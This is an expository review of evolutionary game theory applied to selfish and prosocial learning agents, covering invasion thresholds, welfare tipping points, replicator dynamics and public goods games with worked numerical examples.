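# Invasion thresholds and tipping points when selfish learners spread through prosocial populations

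## Types, returns and thresholds

A population of learning agents can include some that learn to maximise only their own reward and others whose training objective also counts what the rest of the group receives. The mix matters most in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. It raises the questions of whether selfish agents multiply once a few are present and how much the group loses if they do. Researchers usually study these questions with evolutionary game theory, which treats payoffs as reproductive success, so that whatever earns more becomes more common. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) traces the field to work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s.

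### A river and an orchard

Clean Up is a simulated game that researchers use to study cooperation among reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn by trial and reward. Agents earn reward by picking apples. The apples grow faster when a nearby river is cleaner, but the river stays clean only if some agents spend time cleaning it instead of picking apples. An agent that never cleans picks more apples than one that does, but if no agents clean, they all get few apples.

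*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of such games that includes Clean Up, uses a formal test for a dilemma of this kind. Players must get a higher return when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and higher than a lone cooperator gets among defectors. Defecting must also bring a higher return than cooperating either when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). Either condition is enough, so the test admits some games in which defecting is only sometimes the better choice. Both fear and greed are present in a harvesting game from *OpenSocialJax* (2026). Five agents running on the language model GPT-6-Luna played it at every possible split between cooperators and defectors, each with its role written into its prompt, and defecting brought a higher return at every number of cooperating co-players.

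### What an agent values and what it collects

An agent's type is what it is built to value, and it stays fixed while the agent learns how to act. A selfish learner has its own reward as its only objective. For a prosocial learner there are several recipes. Under reward exchange, one of the methods in *SocialJax*, agent $i$ in a group of $n$ learns from the signal

$$U_i = k\,r_i + \frac{1-k}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j ,$$

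where $r_i$ is its own reward and $k$ the weight it keeps on that reward. Setting $k=1$ gives a selfish learner. At $k=1/n$ an apple counts the same whoever eats it. Another method, social value orientation, subtracts a penalty when the ratio between the others' average reward and the agent's own strays from a target, so an agent with an even ratio as its target learns to care about fair division.

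None of this changes the number of apples the agent ends up with, which is its material return. Suppose two agents share a river, and one of them has $k=1/2$. If it cleans, it picks 2 apples and its partner picks 10, so its training signal is 6. If it does not clean, each picks 4, so its training signal is 4. It therefore learns to clean, and its material return falls from 4 to 2.

Whether its type spreads depends on the 2, not the 6. In the model in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change* (Sandholm, 1998), biases shape what players do, but only the payoffs of the game determine which biases survive. Players switch strategies quickly, while the mix of biases changes only through slow turnover in the population. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) also assumes that behaviour settles before the mix of types has shifted appreciably.

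The assumption that learning has finished is convenient but sometimes wrong. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) drops it by recording what each type earns after a given number of learning steps, whether or not learning has finished. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) omits the slow process, in which agents copy or replace one another. Its 200,000 agents persist and adjust their own policies after each encounter.

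### The two-type payoff table

When learning is fast and selection is slow, four numbers describe a population of two types that meet in random pairs. Each number is an average material return once the agents have learned. In its label, the first letter gives the earner's type and the second gives the partner's.

| | Partner is prosocial | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial learner earns | $a_{PP}$ | $a_{PS}$ |
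| Selfish learner earns | $a_{SP}$ | $a_{SS}$ |

Let $s$ be the selfish share, the fraction of the population that is selfish. Any agent then meets a selfish partner with probability $s$, and the two types earn on average

$$R_P(s) = (1-s)\,a_{PP} + s\,a_{PS}, \qquad R_S(s) = (1-s)\,a_{SP} + s\,a_{SS}.$$

Plotted against $s$, these are the return curves of the two types. The replicator equation turns them into a forecast. It makes a type's share grow in proportion to how far its return exceeds the population average, which for two types reduces to

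$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s(1-s)\,[R_S(s) - R_P(s)].$$

Traulsen and Hauert interpret the equation in two ways. Agents may reproduce at a rate proportional to their payoff, or they may imitate agents with higher payoffs, with a probability proportional to the expected gain. An operator who keeps redeploying whichever program got the higher payoff would produce similar dynamics.

Everything now turns on the sign of the bracket. Write $A = a_{PP} - a_{SP}$ for the prosocial learner's advantage when the partner is prosocial, and $B = a_{SS} - a_{PS}$ for the selfish learner's advantage when the partner is selfish. Then

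$$R_P(s) - R_S(s) = (1-s)A - sB,$$

and the two types earn the same where $(1-s)A = sB$, that is, at

$$s^* = \frac{A}{A+B} = \frac{a_{PP}-a_{SP}}{(a_{PP}-a_{SP})+(a_{SS}-a_{PS})}.$$

| $A$ | $B$ | Outcome | Meaning of $s^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | positive | Selfish type dominates | none |
| positive | negative | Prosocial type dominates | none |
| positive | positive | Bistability: either type can win | invasion threshold |
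| negative | negative | Coexistence | stable mixture |
| zero | zero | Neither type is favoured | none |

The same formula covers two cases. When $A$ and $B$ are both positive, each type does best among its own kind. If the share of selfish agents rises slightly above $s^*$, selfishness brings a higher return and more agents become selfish, so the population keeps moving away from $s^*$ in whichever direction it starts. When both are negative, each type does best when rare, so a selfish share above $s^*$ lowers the return to selfishness and the share falls back to $s^*$. The Hawk-Dove game is the textbook example. In the version that Bouteiller and colleagues use, two doves get 1 each, a hawk takes 2 from a dove and the dove gets nothing, and two hawks injure each other. If each injured hawk gets −3, the formula gives a stable population with 25% hawks. When $A$ and $B$ have opposite signs,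 the formula still returns a number in most cases, but it lies outside the range from 0 to 1 and so cannot be a population share.

A worked example with invented figures: let $a_{PP}=10$, $a_{PS}=0$, $a_{SP}=8$ and $a_{SS}=3$. Then $A=2$, $B=3$ and $s^*=0.4$.

| Selfish share | Prosocial return | Selfish return | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
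| 0.6 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The selfish type dies out if it starts at 20% of the population, but if it starts at 60% it takes over and the average return falls to 3. If $a_{SP}$ rises from 8 to 11, a selfish learner earns more from a prosocial partner than another prosocial learner would. $A$ then becomes −1, the threshold disappears, and selfish agents spread from any starting share. The existence of a threshold therefore depends on whether prosocial agents do better with each other than a selfish agent does with them.

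In the donation game, an unconditional cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give its partner a larger benefit $b$. This makes $A=-c$ and $B=c$, so defectors earn $c$ more than cooperators at every mixture of the two types.

Learners of a given type can change their actions in response to their partners, so the same game can produce quite different type tables. McAvoy and colleagues let agents play the donation game repeatedly, with $b=2$ and $c=1$ throughout. They paired selfish learners with fairness-minded learners, which try to raise the pair's joint payoff when returns are nearly equal and to narrow the gap when they are not. The selfish type dominated with fewer than about 20 learning steps. With somewhat more steps the table became bistable, and beyond roughly 60 the fairness-minded type dominated.

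### Groups larger than two

Rivers and orchards involve more than pairs. Suppose that groups of $n$ form at random from a large population. A given agent has $n-1$ groupmates, and the number of them who are selfish, $m$, follows a binomial distribution. If $P_m$ is what a prosocial agent earns beside $m$ selfish groupmates, and $S_m$ what a selfish agent earns in the same position, then

$$R_P(s) = \sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{m}s^m(1-s)^{n-1-m}P_m ,$$

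and likewise for $R_S$ with $S_m$. The replicator equation keeps its form.

The simplest case is the linear public goods game, in which the group's contributions are multiplied by a factor $r$ and shared equally among all $n$ members, including those who gave nothing. Contributors get back only $r/n$ of each unit they give. Traulsen and Hauert show that a contributor who gives $c$ earns $(1-r/n)c$ less on average than a free-rider, whatever the mix of the two in the population, so contributors always decline in frequency when $r<n$.

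When returns depend unevenly on the number of cooperators, a game in larger groups can have several mixed populations at which the two types earn the same, while a pair game has at most one. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) studies the sequence of differences $S_m - P_m$, the gain from being selfish beside $m$ selfish groupmates. The number of such populations equals the number of times this sequence changes sign, or falls short of it by an even number. A pair game has only two differences, so its sequence can change sign at most once.

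One game can have both a stable mixture of selfish and prosocial agents and an invasion threshold, even in groups of three. In this example, each agent starts with 3 apples, everyone receives 9 more if at least two members clean the river, and each cleaner gives up 3. Prosocial agents clean and selfish agents do not. If the other two members both clean, a selfish agent gets 12 apples and a prosocial one gets 9. If only one of them cleans, a selfish agent gets 3 and a prosocial one gets 9, because its cleaning brings the number of cleaners to two. If neither cleans, a selfish agent gets 3 and a prosocial one gets 0. The gains from selfishness are therefore +3, −6 and +3. When a share $s$ of the population is selfish, the average gain is $3(1-6s+6s^2)$, which is zero at about $s=0.21$ and $s=0.79$. Rare selfish agents spread, but only to 21% of the population, where the mix is stable. If a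 shock pushes their share above 79%, they take over completely. A measurement taken only at low selfish shares would miss this threshold.

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, found a similar pattern in a model of AI researchers who either follow an ethics norm or ignore it. A group avoids the risk of a loss only if enough of its members comply. Within any group, defectors' payoffs exceed compliers' by exactly the cost of complying. Selection still favours compliance in small groups under some settings, because a complier's own action helps decide whether its group succeeds, so compliers are in successful groups more often. This advantage vanishes as groups grow and each agent's action matters less.

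### Finite populations

The replicator equation is deterministic and describes an infinite population. The Moran process is the standard model for a finite one. At each step, it picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Traulsen and Hauert set fitness to $1-w+w\pi$, where $\pi$ is the agent's payoff and $w$ measures how strongly payoffs affect fitness. At $w=0$, the population changes only by random drift.

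The threshold shifts in small populations because no agent can be its own partner. With $j$ selfish agents among $N$, a selfish agent has only $j-1$ possible selfish partners, while a prosocial agent has $j$, so selfish agents are slightly more likely to be paired with a prosocial partner. In the worked example above (threshold 0.4), the returns in a population of ten cross at $j=2.6$, so two selfish agents earn less than the others, but three earn more. In a population of 100 they cross at $j=38.6$, close to the 40 implied by the infinite-population threshold.

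Chance also means that a threshold no longer guarantees the outcome, because random fluctuations can carry the population across it or let even a single disadvantaged newcomer take over. Without new mutations, every finite population eventually consists of one type, even when the replicator equation predicts coexistence. In coexistence games, the time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so it can be very long. In *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025), the finite process first followed the replicator dynamics and only later moved to one of the single-type states. The equation therefore describes the early and middle course of an invasion reasonably well, but is less reliable for its end.

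### Three meanings of "tipping point"

The invasion threshold is the selfish share above which selfish agents earn more than prosocial ones and keep spreading. The welfare tipping point, which need not coincide with it, is the selfish share or number at which the group's total return drops sharply, whichever type is then earning more.

In a simple example, ten agents share one river. If at least four of them clean it, each agent can pick four apples plus one for every cleaner. If fewer than four clean, the river clogs and each can pick only two. Cleaning takes time, so a cleaner picks two fewer apples than it otherwise could. Prosocial agents always clean and selfish agents never do.

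| Selfish agents | Each prosocial agent earns | Each selfish agent earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | – | 120 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 104 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 88 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 72 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| 10 | – | 2 | 20 |

Selfish agents get two more apples than cleaners in every mixed population, so they spread from the first one onward. Yet the total falls by 8 with each of the first six selfish agents and then by 58 with the seventh. Selection works against the cleaners throughout, but an observer who watched only the total might conclude that the group tolerates six selfish agents. The pair example with $s^*=0.4$ shows the reverse, because the average return declines smoothly through the share at which the selfish type begins to win.

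The position of the cliff is related to what *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls the minimum viable coalition size, the smallest number of cooperators at which each of them does better than a defector does when everyone defects. On this river it is four. Total returns can also change abruptly without a clogged river. In Sandholm's model the mix of biases changes smoothly, but in a coordination game, where an action is more rewarding the more others take it, a small shift in biases can remove the equilibrium the agents were playing. Many agents then switch actions at once.

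Research on conventions uses a different threshold, the critical size of a committed minority. This is the smallest number of agents who, by never changing their own behaviour, can make everyone else change theirs. No type reproduces in these studies. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a human experiment in which researchers added bots to ten groups. The bots always used a new name and made up 15% to 35% of each group. In a model calibrated to the experiment, the critical mass was about 25%. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), experiments by Andreoni and colleagues showed that measurable features of a population can predict where it will tip.

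The threshold varies widely among language models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 or 48 agents settle on one of two arbitrary letters, then introduced agents that always gave the other. The share needed to flip the rest ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat, and it depended on the letter the population had first settled on.

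These percentages do not carry over to selfish and prosocial learners, because matching a letter involves no temptation to defect. In *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) fix some agents as permanent cooperators or defectors and let the others follow their payoffs. In a stag hunt, where cooperating pays best if enough others do it, the critical size of the committed group is set by the unstable point that separates the two outcomes in the replicator equation. If there are more committed cooperators than this, all the adaptable agents cooperate too, while enough committed defectors make cooperation unattainable. A prisoner's dilemma has no such point, and all the adaptable agents end up defecting and exploiting the committed cooperators, however many there are.

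## The view that any selfish agent can invade

In a prisoner's dilemma, agents who always cooperate earn less than defectors, however many cooperators there are. On one view, the same is true of prosocial agents in social dilemmas generally. A prosocial agent gives up some of its material return to benefit others, while a selfish agent in the same position gets the same benefits and gives up nothing. Selfish agents therefore earn more as soon as they appear, and they spread until no prosocial agents remain.

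### A constant advantage

The clearest case is the donation game, which *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes as the benchmark for testing how cooperation evolves. Suppose that every prosocial agent is an unconditional altruist, which pays $c$ to give any partner $b$, and that selfish agents never give. At a selfish share $s$, the average returns in random pairs are

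$$R_P(s) = b(1-s) - c, \qquad R_S(s) = b(1-s).$$

Both types receive $b(1-s)$ from their partners, but only altruists lose $c$. The two return curves are therefore parallel lines a distance $c$ apart. They never cross, so there is no invasion threshold.

The average return of the whole population is

$$(1-s)\,[\,b(1-s)-c\,] + s\,b(1-s) = (b-c)(1-s),$$

which falls in a straight line from $b-c$ to zero as the selfish share rises. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, the figures are:

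| Selfish share | Altruist's return | Selfish agent's return | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | – | 0 | 0 |

The first selfish agent earns 3 while the altruists around it earn 2. As more selfish agents appear, each of them earns less. Once their share passes $c/b$, which is one third here, they earn less than everyone did in the original population of altruists. They still spread, because selection depends on how their earnings compare with those of the remaining altruists, who earn even less.

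### A gradual takeover that looks sudden

Putting the constant advantage into the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = c\,s(1-s).$$

The solution is an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The ratio of selfish agents to altruists, $s/(1-s)$, grows exponentially at rate $c$. Going from 1% to 99% selfish raises this ratio from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so this takes about $9.2/c$ time units, where the length of a unit depends on how quickly agents reproduce or copy one another. The benefit $b$ does not appear in the equation, so a larger benefit increases the group's loss but does not change the speed of the takeover.

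Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (2020), in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks*, solved the equation numerically for $b=1.8$ and $c=0.3$, starting with 95% cooperators and 5% defectors. The cooperators had almost disappeared after about 25 time units, so their large initial majority had only delayed the outcome.

Such a takeover can look like a sudden collapse when plotted against time. With $b=3$ and $c=1$ again, and 1% selfish agents at the start, the average return falls from 1.98 to 1.8 over the first 2.4 time units, then from 1.8 to 0.2 over the next 4.4. The contrast is greater if the population starts with one selfish agent in a million. The selfish type then takes about 9.2 time units to reach 1% of the population, during which the group loses no more than 1% of its return. Going from 1% to 99% takes about the same time.

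The selfish agents' advantage is constant throughout, but the group's average return changes little for a long time and then crashes, so an observer might look for a trigger. The speed changes because of the factor $s(1-s)$. Growth is slow at first because there are few selfish agents to copy, and slow at the end because there are few altruists left to replace. At 50% selfish, the average return falls about 25 times as fast as at 1%.

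Two tests distinguish this pattern from a real threshold. One is to plot the average return against the selfish share instead of time, which turns the crash into a straight line. The other is to remove some of the selfish agents. If an operator cuts their share from 50% to 10%, the remaining selfish agents die out in a population with an invasion threshold of 40%, but in the donation game with $c=1$ they are back at 50% after 2.2 time units.

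### From pairs to groups

The argument carries over to the linear public goods game, with contributions of $c$, a multiplier $r$ and groups of $n$. *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* (2019) gives the average returns, which in terms of the selfish share are

$$R_P(s) = \frac{rc}{n}\,[\,1+(n-1)(1-s)\,] - c, \qquad R_S(s) = \frac{rc}{n}\,(n-1)(1-s).$$

A free-rider's payoff exceeds a contributor's by $(1-r/n)c$, the constant that Traulsen and Hauert found. This gap is positive as long as $r$ is smaller than $n$, so free-riders take over along the same S-shaped curve. The average return, $(r-1)c(1-s)$, again falls linearly as their share $s$ grows.

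Free-riders take over faster in larger groups. With $r=3$ and $c=1$, the average return falls from 2 to 0 as they spread, in groups of any size. In groups of five, free-riders earn 0.4 more than contributors and take about 23 time units to go from 1% to 99% of the population. In groups of 50, they earn 0.94 more and take fewer than 10 time units, because a contributor gets back very little of what it gives.

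The straight line and the constant gap both depend on linear payoffs, but the payoffs in the earlier example of three agents and a river were nonlinear.

### Prosocial agents that choose their actions

An unconditional altruist is a crude model of a prosocial learner, which may learn to give a lot in some situations and nothing in others. Economists have studied a more general case, in which agents can have any values and each does what is best by its own.

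Ely and Yilankaya show in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* that when agents meet at random, selection on material return forces the population's overall behaviour to a Nash equilibrium of the material game, a state in which no agent could raise its material return by changing only its own action. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only such state is universal defection. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) find in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* that when agents cannot see each other's types and society forms a large number of subgroups, selfish preferences are locally stable in essentially any standard environment, so a population of selfish agents resists small numbers of newcomers with other values. In a large set of environments, selfish preferences are also globally stable.

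The reasoning is easiest to follow in Alger and Weibull's survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018). They assume that the population is very large, groups form at random, and each agent's type is private. They also assume that agents have already settled on the actions that are best by their own values, given the mix of types around them.

1. Everyone is of the same prosocial type, and they all take some action $x$, which is best by their own values when the others do the same.
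2. A few selfish agents arrive. Because they are rare and groups form at random, nearly all of their groupmates are prosocial agents doing $x$. The same is true of the prosocial agents' groupmates.
3. The prosocial agents cannot tell who is selfish, so they cannot treat a selfish groupmate differently. They can respond only to the overall mix, which has barely changed.
4. A selfish agent picks whatever action has the highest material return when the others do $x$. Prosocial agents face the same groupmates but stick to $x$. Unless $x$ happens to be the materially best action too, the selfish agents earn more and their type grows.

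The argument also works in reverse. In a population of selfish agents, everyone already takes a materially best action, so a rare newcomer that acts differently because it values something else earns less. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends the first half of the argument to games with any number of players, with each player drawn from a separate population, such as buyers and sellers. If types are hidden, every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the material game.

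A fishing game from Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, shows how this plays out when prosocial agents adjust their behaviour. Two agents fish in the same lake. An agent that makes an effort $x$ while its partner makes an effort $y$ has a material return of $(10-y/2)x-x^2$, so each agent's fishing makes the other's less productive. Suppose that prosocial agents value their partner's return as much as their own. Alger's formulas for hidden types then give these results:

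| Selfish share | Prosocial effort | Selfish effort | Prosocial return | Selfish return | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 3.33 | 4.17 | 16.67 | 17.36 | 16.67 |
| 0.5 | 3.18 | 4.09 | 15.91 | 16.74 | 16.32 |
| near 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 15.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |

Prosocial agents fish less as the selfish share rises, which widens the selfish agents' lead from 0.69 to 1.00. There is therefore no threshold here either. The group loses only 4% of its return. How easily selfish agents invade is a separate question from how much damage they do, and the theory of hidden types covers only the first.

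The four steps above concern rare newcomers, so on their own they do not guarantee that selfish agents go on to take over. Selection also does not remove prosocial values that make no difference to behaviour. Alger and Weibull give the example of a coordination game in which two agents earn 2 each if both choose one option, 1 each if both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. An agent committed to the better option earns as much as selfish agents who have already settled on it, so selection does not drive it out. According to Alger, the result of Ok and Vega-Redondo holds in finite populations if they are large enough, but in small ones a single newcomer can change how everyone else behaves, and then step 3 fails.

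Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, ran a similar selection process on reinforcement learners playing Clean Up. Each of 50 agents had a small neural network, in effect its type, that turned the recent rewards of all the players into an extra reward for that agent. The agents learned how to act under their current networks, while a slower process copied and mutated the networks of agents whose own returns were high. With groups of five drawn at random, the total reward in Clean Up stayed near zero, no better than without the networks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the networks evolving selfishly.

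The agents did very well when the researchers instead grouped frequent cleaners together. They did equally well in random groups if all five members used the same network and selection favoured networks with a high group return. The experiment therefore supports the view's prediction when matching is random and selection acts on individual returns. It is weaker evidence about invasion itself, because the researchers did not add selfish agents to an established prosocial population.

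### What the conclusion depends on

The argument works only if a selfish agent receives as much from others as a prosocial agent would in its place. In the donation game, unconditional giving and random matching ensure this. It doesn't matter there whether types are hidden, since unconditional altruists would give to a selfish partner even if they recognised it. In the more general theory, agents may give or withhold as they like, so the argument relies on hidden types instead of unconditional giving. Because types are hidden, no one can single out the selfish agents.

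Both rival views reject the assumption that prosocial agents give unconditionally. Those who expect cooperation to hold up to a critical number of selfish agents cite contributors who give only if enough others do. Those who expect prosocial learners to displace selfish ones cite learners that respond to how their partners behave. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* notes that in a repeated donation game, the player who cooperates less always earns more than its partner. That player may still earn less than the rest of the population if its partners stop giving to it.

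Selfish values also lead less reliably to selfish behaviour when interactions are repeated. Alger and Weibull's framework covers repeated games, where an action is a whole plan for responding to what others do. If partners stop helping defectors, cooperating may bring the highest material return. Selfish agents could then enter a prosocial population without lowering anyone's return.

The displacement view rejects the assumption of random matching. Suppose each agent meets its own type with probability $r$ and a random partner otherwise ($r$ is no longer the public goods multiplier here). The selfish agents' lead in the donation game changes from $c$ to $c-rb$. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, altruists earn more at every selfish share once $r$ exceeds one third. Fixed neighbours can have a similar effect. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias used the same payoffs under which cooperators had died out in their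 well-mixed population, but placed 1,000 agents on networks where each interacted only with its neighbours, of which it had four on average. After a million steps, the median share of cooperators was between 66% and 79%, depending on the network.

The displacement view also denies that types are hidden, and the theory's results depend on whether they are. Tu and Juang describe a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is no longer stable if agents have any chance of seeing each other's types. A defender of the invasion view can reply that agents have an incentive to fake a visible type. *Recent Developments in Evolution* points out that an agent could do even better by appearing to have the established preferences while having material ones. If such mimics can arise, agents can no longer rely on what they see. Whether mimics do arise depends on how signals and preferences evolve together,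 which the same work describes as an open question.

The remaining assumption is that the game is fixed, though not every change in the game matters. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026), the benefit of a donation is larger when a shared resource is plentiful than when it is depleted. This would not protect unconditional altruists, because a change in $b$ affects both types equally and selfish agents stay ahead by $c$. The average return would no longer follow a straight line, but selfish agents would take over just as fast.

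Fines and rewards change the gap, and some versions of the threshold view rely on them. *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* adds both to the public goods game. Its formula for fines corresponds to a fixed budget per group, divided equally among the free-riders, so each free-rider pays most when free-riders are rare. Suppose groups again have five members, with contributions of 1 that the group triples, and a budget of 1 per group. Free-riders then die out if they start below about 48% of the population and take over if they start above that. If the same budget is spent on rewards instead, each contributor gains most when contributors are rare, as the formula in *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (2023) also implies. Free-riders can then invade from any starting share, but they stop spreading at about 52%.

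## The view that cooperation holds up to a critical number of selfish agents

Many people contribute to a common pool only if enough others do too. A group of them may tolerate one or several free-riders, but at some point the contributors feel exploited and stop. On this view, a prosocial population keeps most of its return as selfish agents appear, until one more of them ends cooperation. This could happen because the contributors withdraw or because the game yields nothing unless a minimum number contribute. Whether selfish agents spread depends on which of these causes the collapse.

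### Contributors who dislike inequality

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, model players who dislike unequal returns. If $x_i$ is the material return of player $i$ in a group of $n$, the player values the outcome at

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,0).$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the player minds being behind others, and $\beta_i$ how much it minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $0 \le \beta_i < 1$ and $\beta_i \le \alpha_i$, so the player minds being behind at least as much as being ahead. A purely selfish player has $\alpha_i=\beta_i=0$.

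These players face a linear public goods game. Each has an endowment $y$ and contributes an amount $g_i$ between 0 and $y$, which gives it a material return of

$$x_i = y - g_i + a\sum_{j} g_j, \qquad \tfrac{1}{n}<a<1.$$

Here $a$, the amount that every member gets back from each unit contributed, takes the place of $r/n$ in the earlier version of the game. Fehr and Schmidt prove the following:

- A player with $a+\beta_i<1$ never contributes. A unit costs it $1-a$, and the most it can get in exchange, by being less far ahead of others, is worth $\beta_i$.
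- Let $k$ be the number of such players. If $k/(n-1)>a/2$, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody contributes.
- If $k/(n-1)<(a+\beta_j-1)/(\alpha_j+\beta_j)$ for every player $j$ with $a+\beta_j>1$, there are also equilibria in which the $k$ free-riders give nothing and everyone else gives the same positive amount.

The last condition comes from a contributor's decision about whether to give one unit less. Giving less would save the contributor $1-a$ and put it less far behind the $k$ free-riders, which is worth $\alpha k/(n-1)$. But it would also move the contributor ahead of the other $n-k-1$ contributors, a loss of $\beta(n-k-1)/(n-1)$. The contributor keeps contributing if this loss is greater than the two gains combined, and rearranging that inequality gives the condition.

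The fraction $k/(n-1)$ is the share of free-riders among a contributor's groupmates. If all contributors have the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the highest share they tolerate is exactly $(a+\beta-1)/(\alpha+\beta)$. The other bound, $a/2$, is a ceiling for any mix of contributors. Because $a$ is less than 1, this ceiling is below one half, so cooperation cannot survive if half or more of a contributor's groupmates are free-riders.

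The number $k$ includes some players who are not purely selfish. With $a=0.8$, for example, a player with $\beta=0.1$ dislikes inequality a little but still contributes nothing. Universal free-riding is always an equilibrium, even when $k=0$, because a lone contributor would lose money and fall behind everyone else. The theory therefore shows that cooperation can survive up to a certain number of free-riders, but not that it will.

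### An example with five players

Suppose five players have 10 units each, $a=0.8$, and the prosocial players have $\alpha=\beta=0.8$. The prosocial players tolerate a share of free-riders of at most $0.6/1.6=0.375$. One selfish player makes up 0.25 of a contributor's four groupmates and two make up 0.5, so the group can tolerate one but not two. The table assumes that contributors give all 10 units whenever an equilibrium allows it.

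| Selfish players | Each prosocial player earns | Each selfish player earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | – | 200 |
| 1 | 32 | 42 | 170 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

To check this, compare what a prosocial player's two options are worth to it if the other prosocial players all contribute 10.

| Selfish players | Value of contributing 10 | Value of contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 34 |
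| 1 | 30 | 28 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 |

With one selfish player, a contributor earns 32 and is 10 behind one of its four groupmates, which lowers its value by $0.8\times10/4=2$, to 30. If it gave nothing, it would earn 34 but be 10 ahead of three groupmates, which would lower its value by 6, to 28. It therefore prefers to contribute. With two selfish players, contributing is worth 24 minus 4, or 20, and giving nothing is worth 26 minus 4, or 22. The contributor stops giving, which leaves the remaining contributors with more free-riders, so they stop too. Giving part of the endowment is never the best choice here, because the value changes linearly between giving nothing and giving everything.

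Most of the loss comes from the contributors' reaction. If the three prosocial players had kept contributing alongside two selfish ones, the total would have been 140. The second selfish player's free-riding lowers the total by 30, and the contributors' withdrawal lowers it by another 90.

A stronger dislike of being behind makes cooperation more fragile. If $\alpha$ is 2 instead of 0.8, a contributor beside a single selfish player values contributing at 27 and withdrawing at 28, so one selfish player is enough to end cooperation.

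The opposite holds if players can pay to reduce each other's returns after seeing who contributed. Contributors who strongly dislike earning less than others are then more willing to punish free-riders, and the threat can make even selfish players contribute. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, everyone in this example can still contribute fully with two selfish players in the group if removing one unit from another player costs the punisher less than 0.2 units. If it costs less than about 0.11 units, one prosocial player can keep four selfish ones contributing.

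### Why the tipping point does not stop an invasion

A group with one selfish player still earns 170 out of a possible 200, but the selfish player earns 42 while each of the others earns 32. If the group is the whole population and one contributor copies the top earner, there are two selfish players and cooperation ends. Selection can therefore push the group towards the critical number, which marks a tipping point in welfare.

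In a large population that forms random groups of five, the outcome depends on what contributors know about their groupmates. Suppose first that types are hidden, so contributors know only the selfish share $s$ of the population. As long as prosocial agents contribute, selfish agents earn $(1-0.8)\times10=2$ more than they do, whatever the value of $s$, because the public goods game is linear. As $s$ rises to 37.5%, the average return falls gradually from 40 to 28.75. At that share, contributors in every group withdraw and the average return drops to 10. Both types then earn 10, so selection no longer favours either.

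Now suppose that agents can see who is in their group and contribute only if it contains at most one selfish member. A selfish agent among four prosocial ones still earns 42, where a prosocial agent in its place would earn 40. But if one of its groupmates is also selfish, the group collapses and the agent earns 10, where a prosocial agent in its place would have kept the group going and earned 32. With two or more selfish groupmates, both types earn 10. The average gain from being selfish is

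$$2(1-s)^4 - 88\,s(1-s)^3 = (1-s)^3(2-90s),$$

which is positive only when $s$ is below 1/45. Selfish agents spread to about 2% of the population and stop there, and the average return falls by only about 2%, to 39.2.

So the same preferences, with the same critical number in each group, can lead to collapse or to a cooperative population with a few free-riders. Cooperation survives in the second case because groups with two selfish members fail while groups with fewer carry on, so selfish agents lose more from failure than prosocial ones do. An agent that stays with the same groupmates for long enough might learn who is selfish. Researchers have since trained reinforcement learners on Fehr and Schmidt's utility function.

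### Games that need a minimum number of contributors

The rules of the game can also create a critical number, even when agents do not react to each other. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2008) models a group that multiplies its members' contributions by a factor $F$ and shares the result equally, but only if at least $M$ of its $n$ members contribute. Otherwise, the contributions are lost. One motivating example is lionesses hunting in Etosha National Park in Namibia, where two are too few to trap prey, three can succeed and four do even better.

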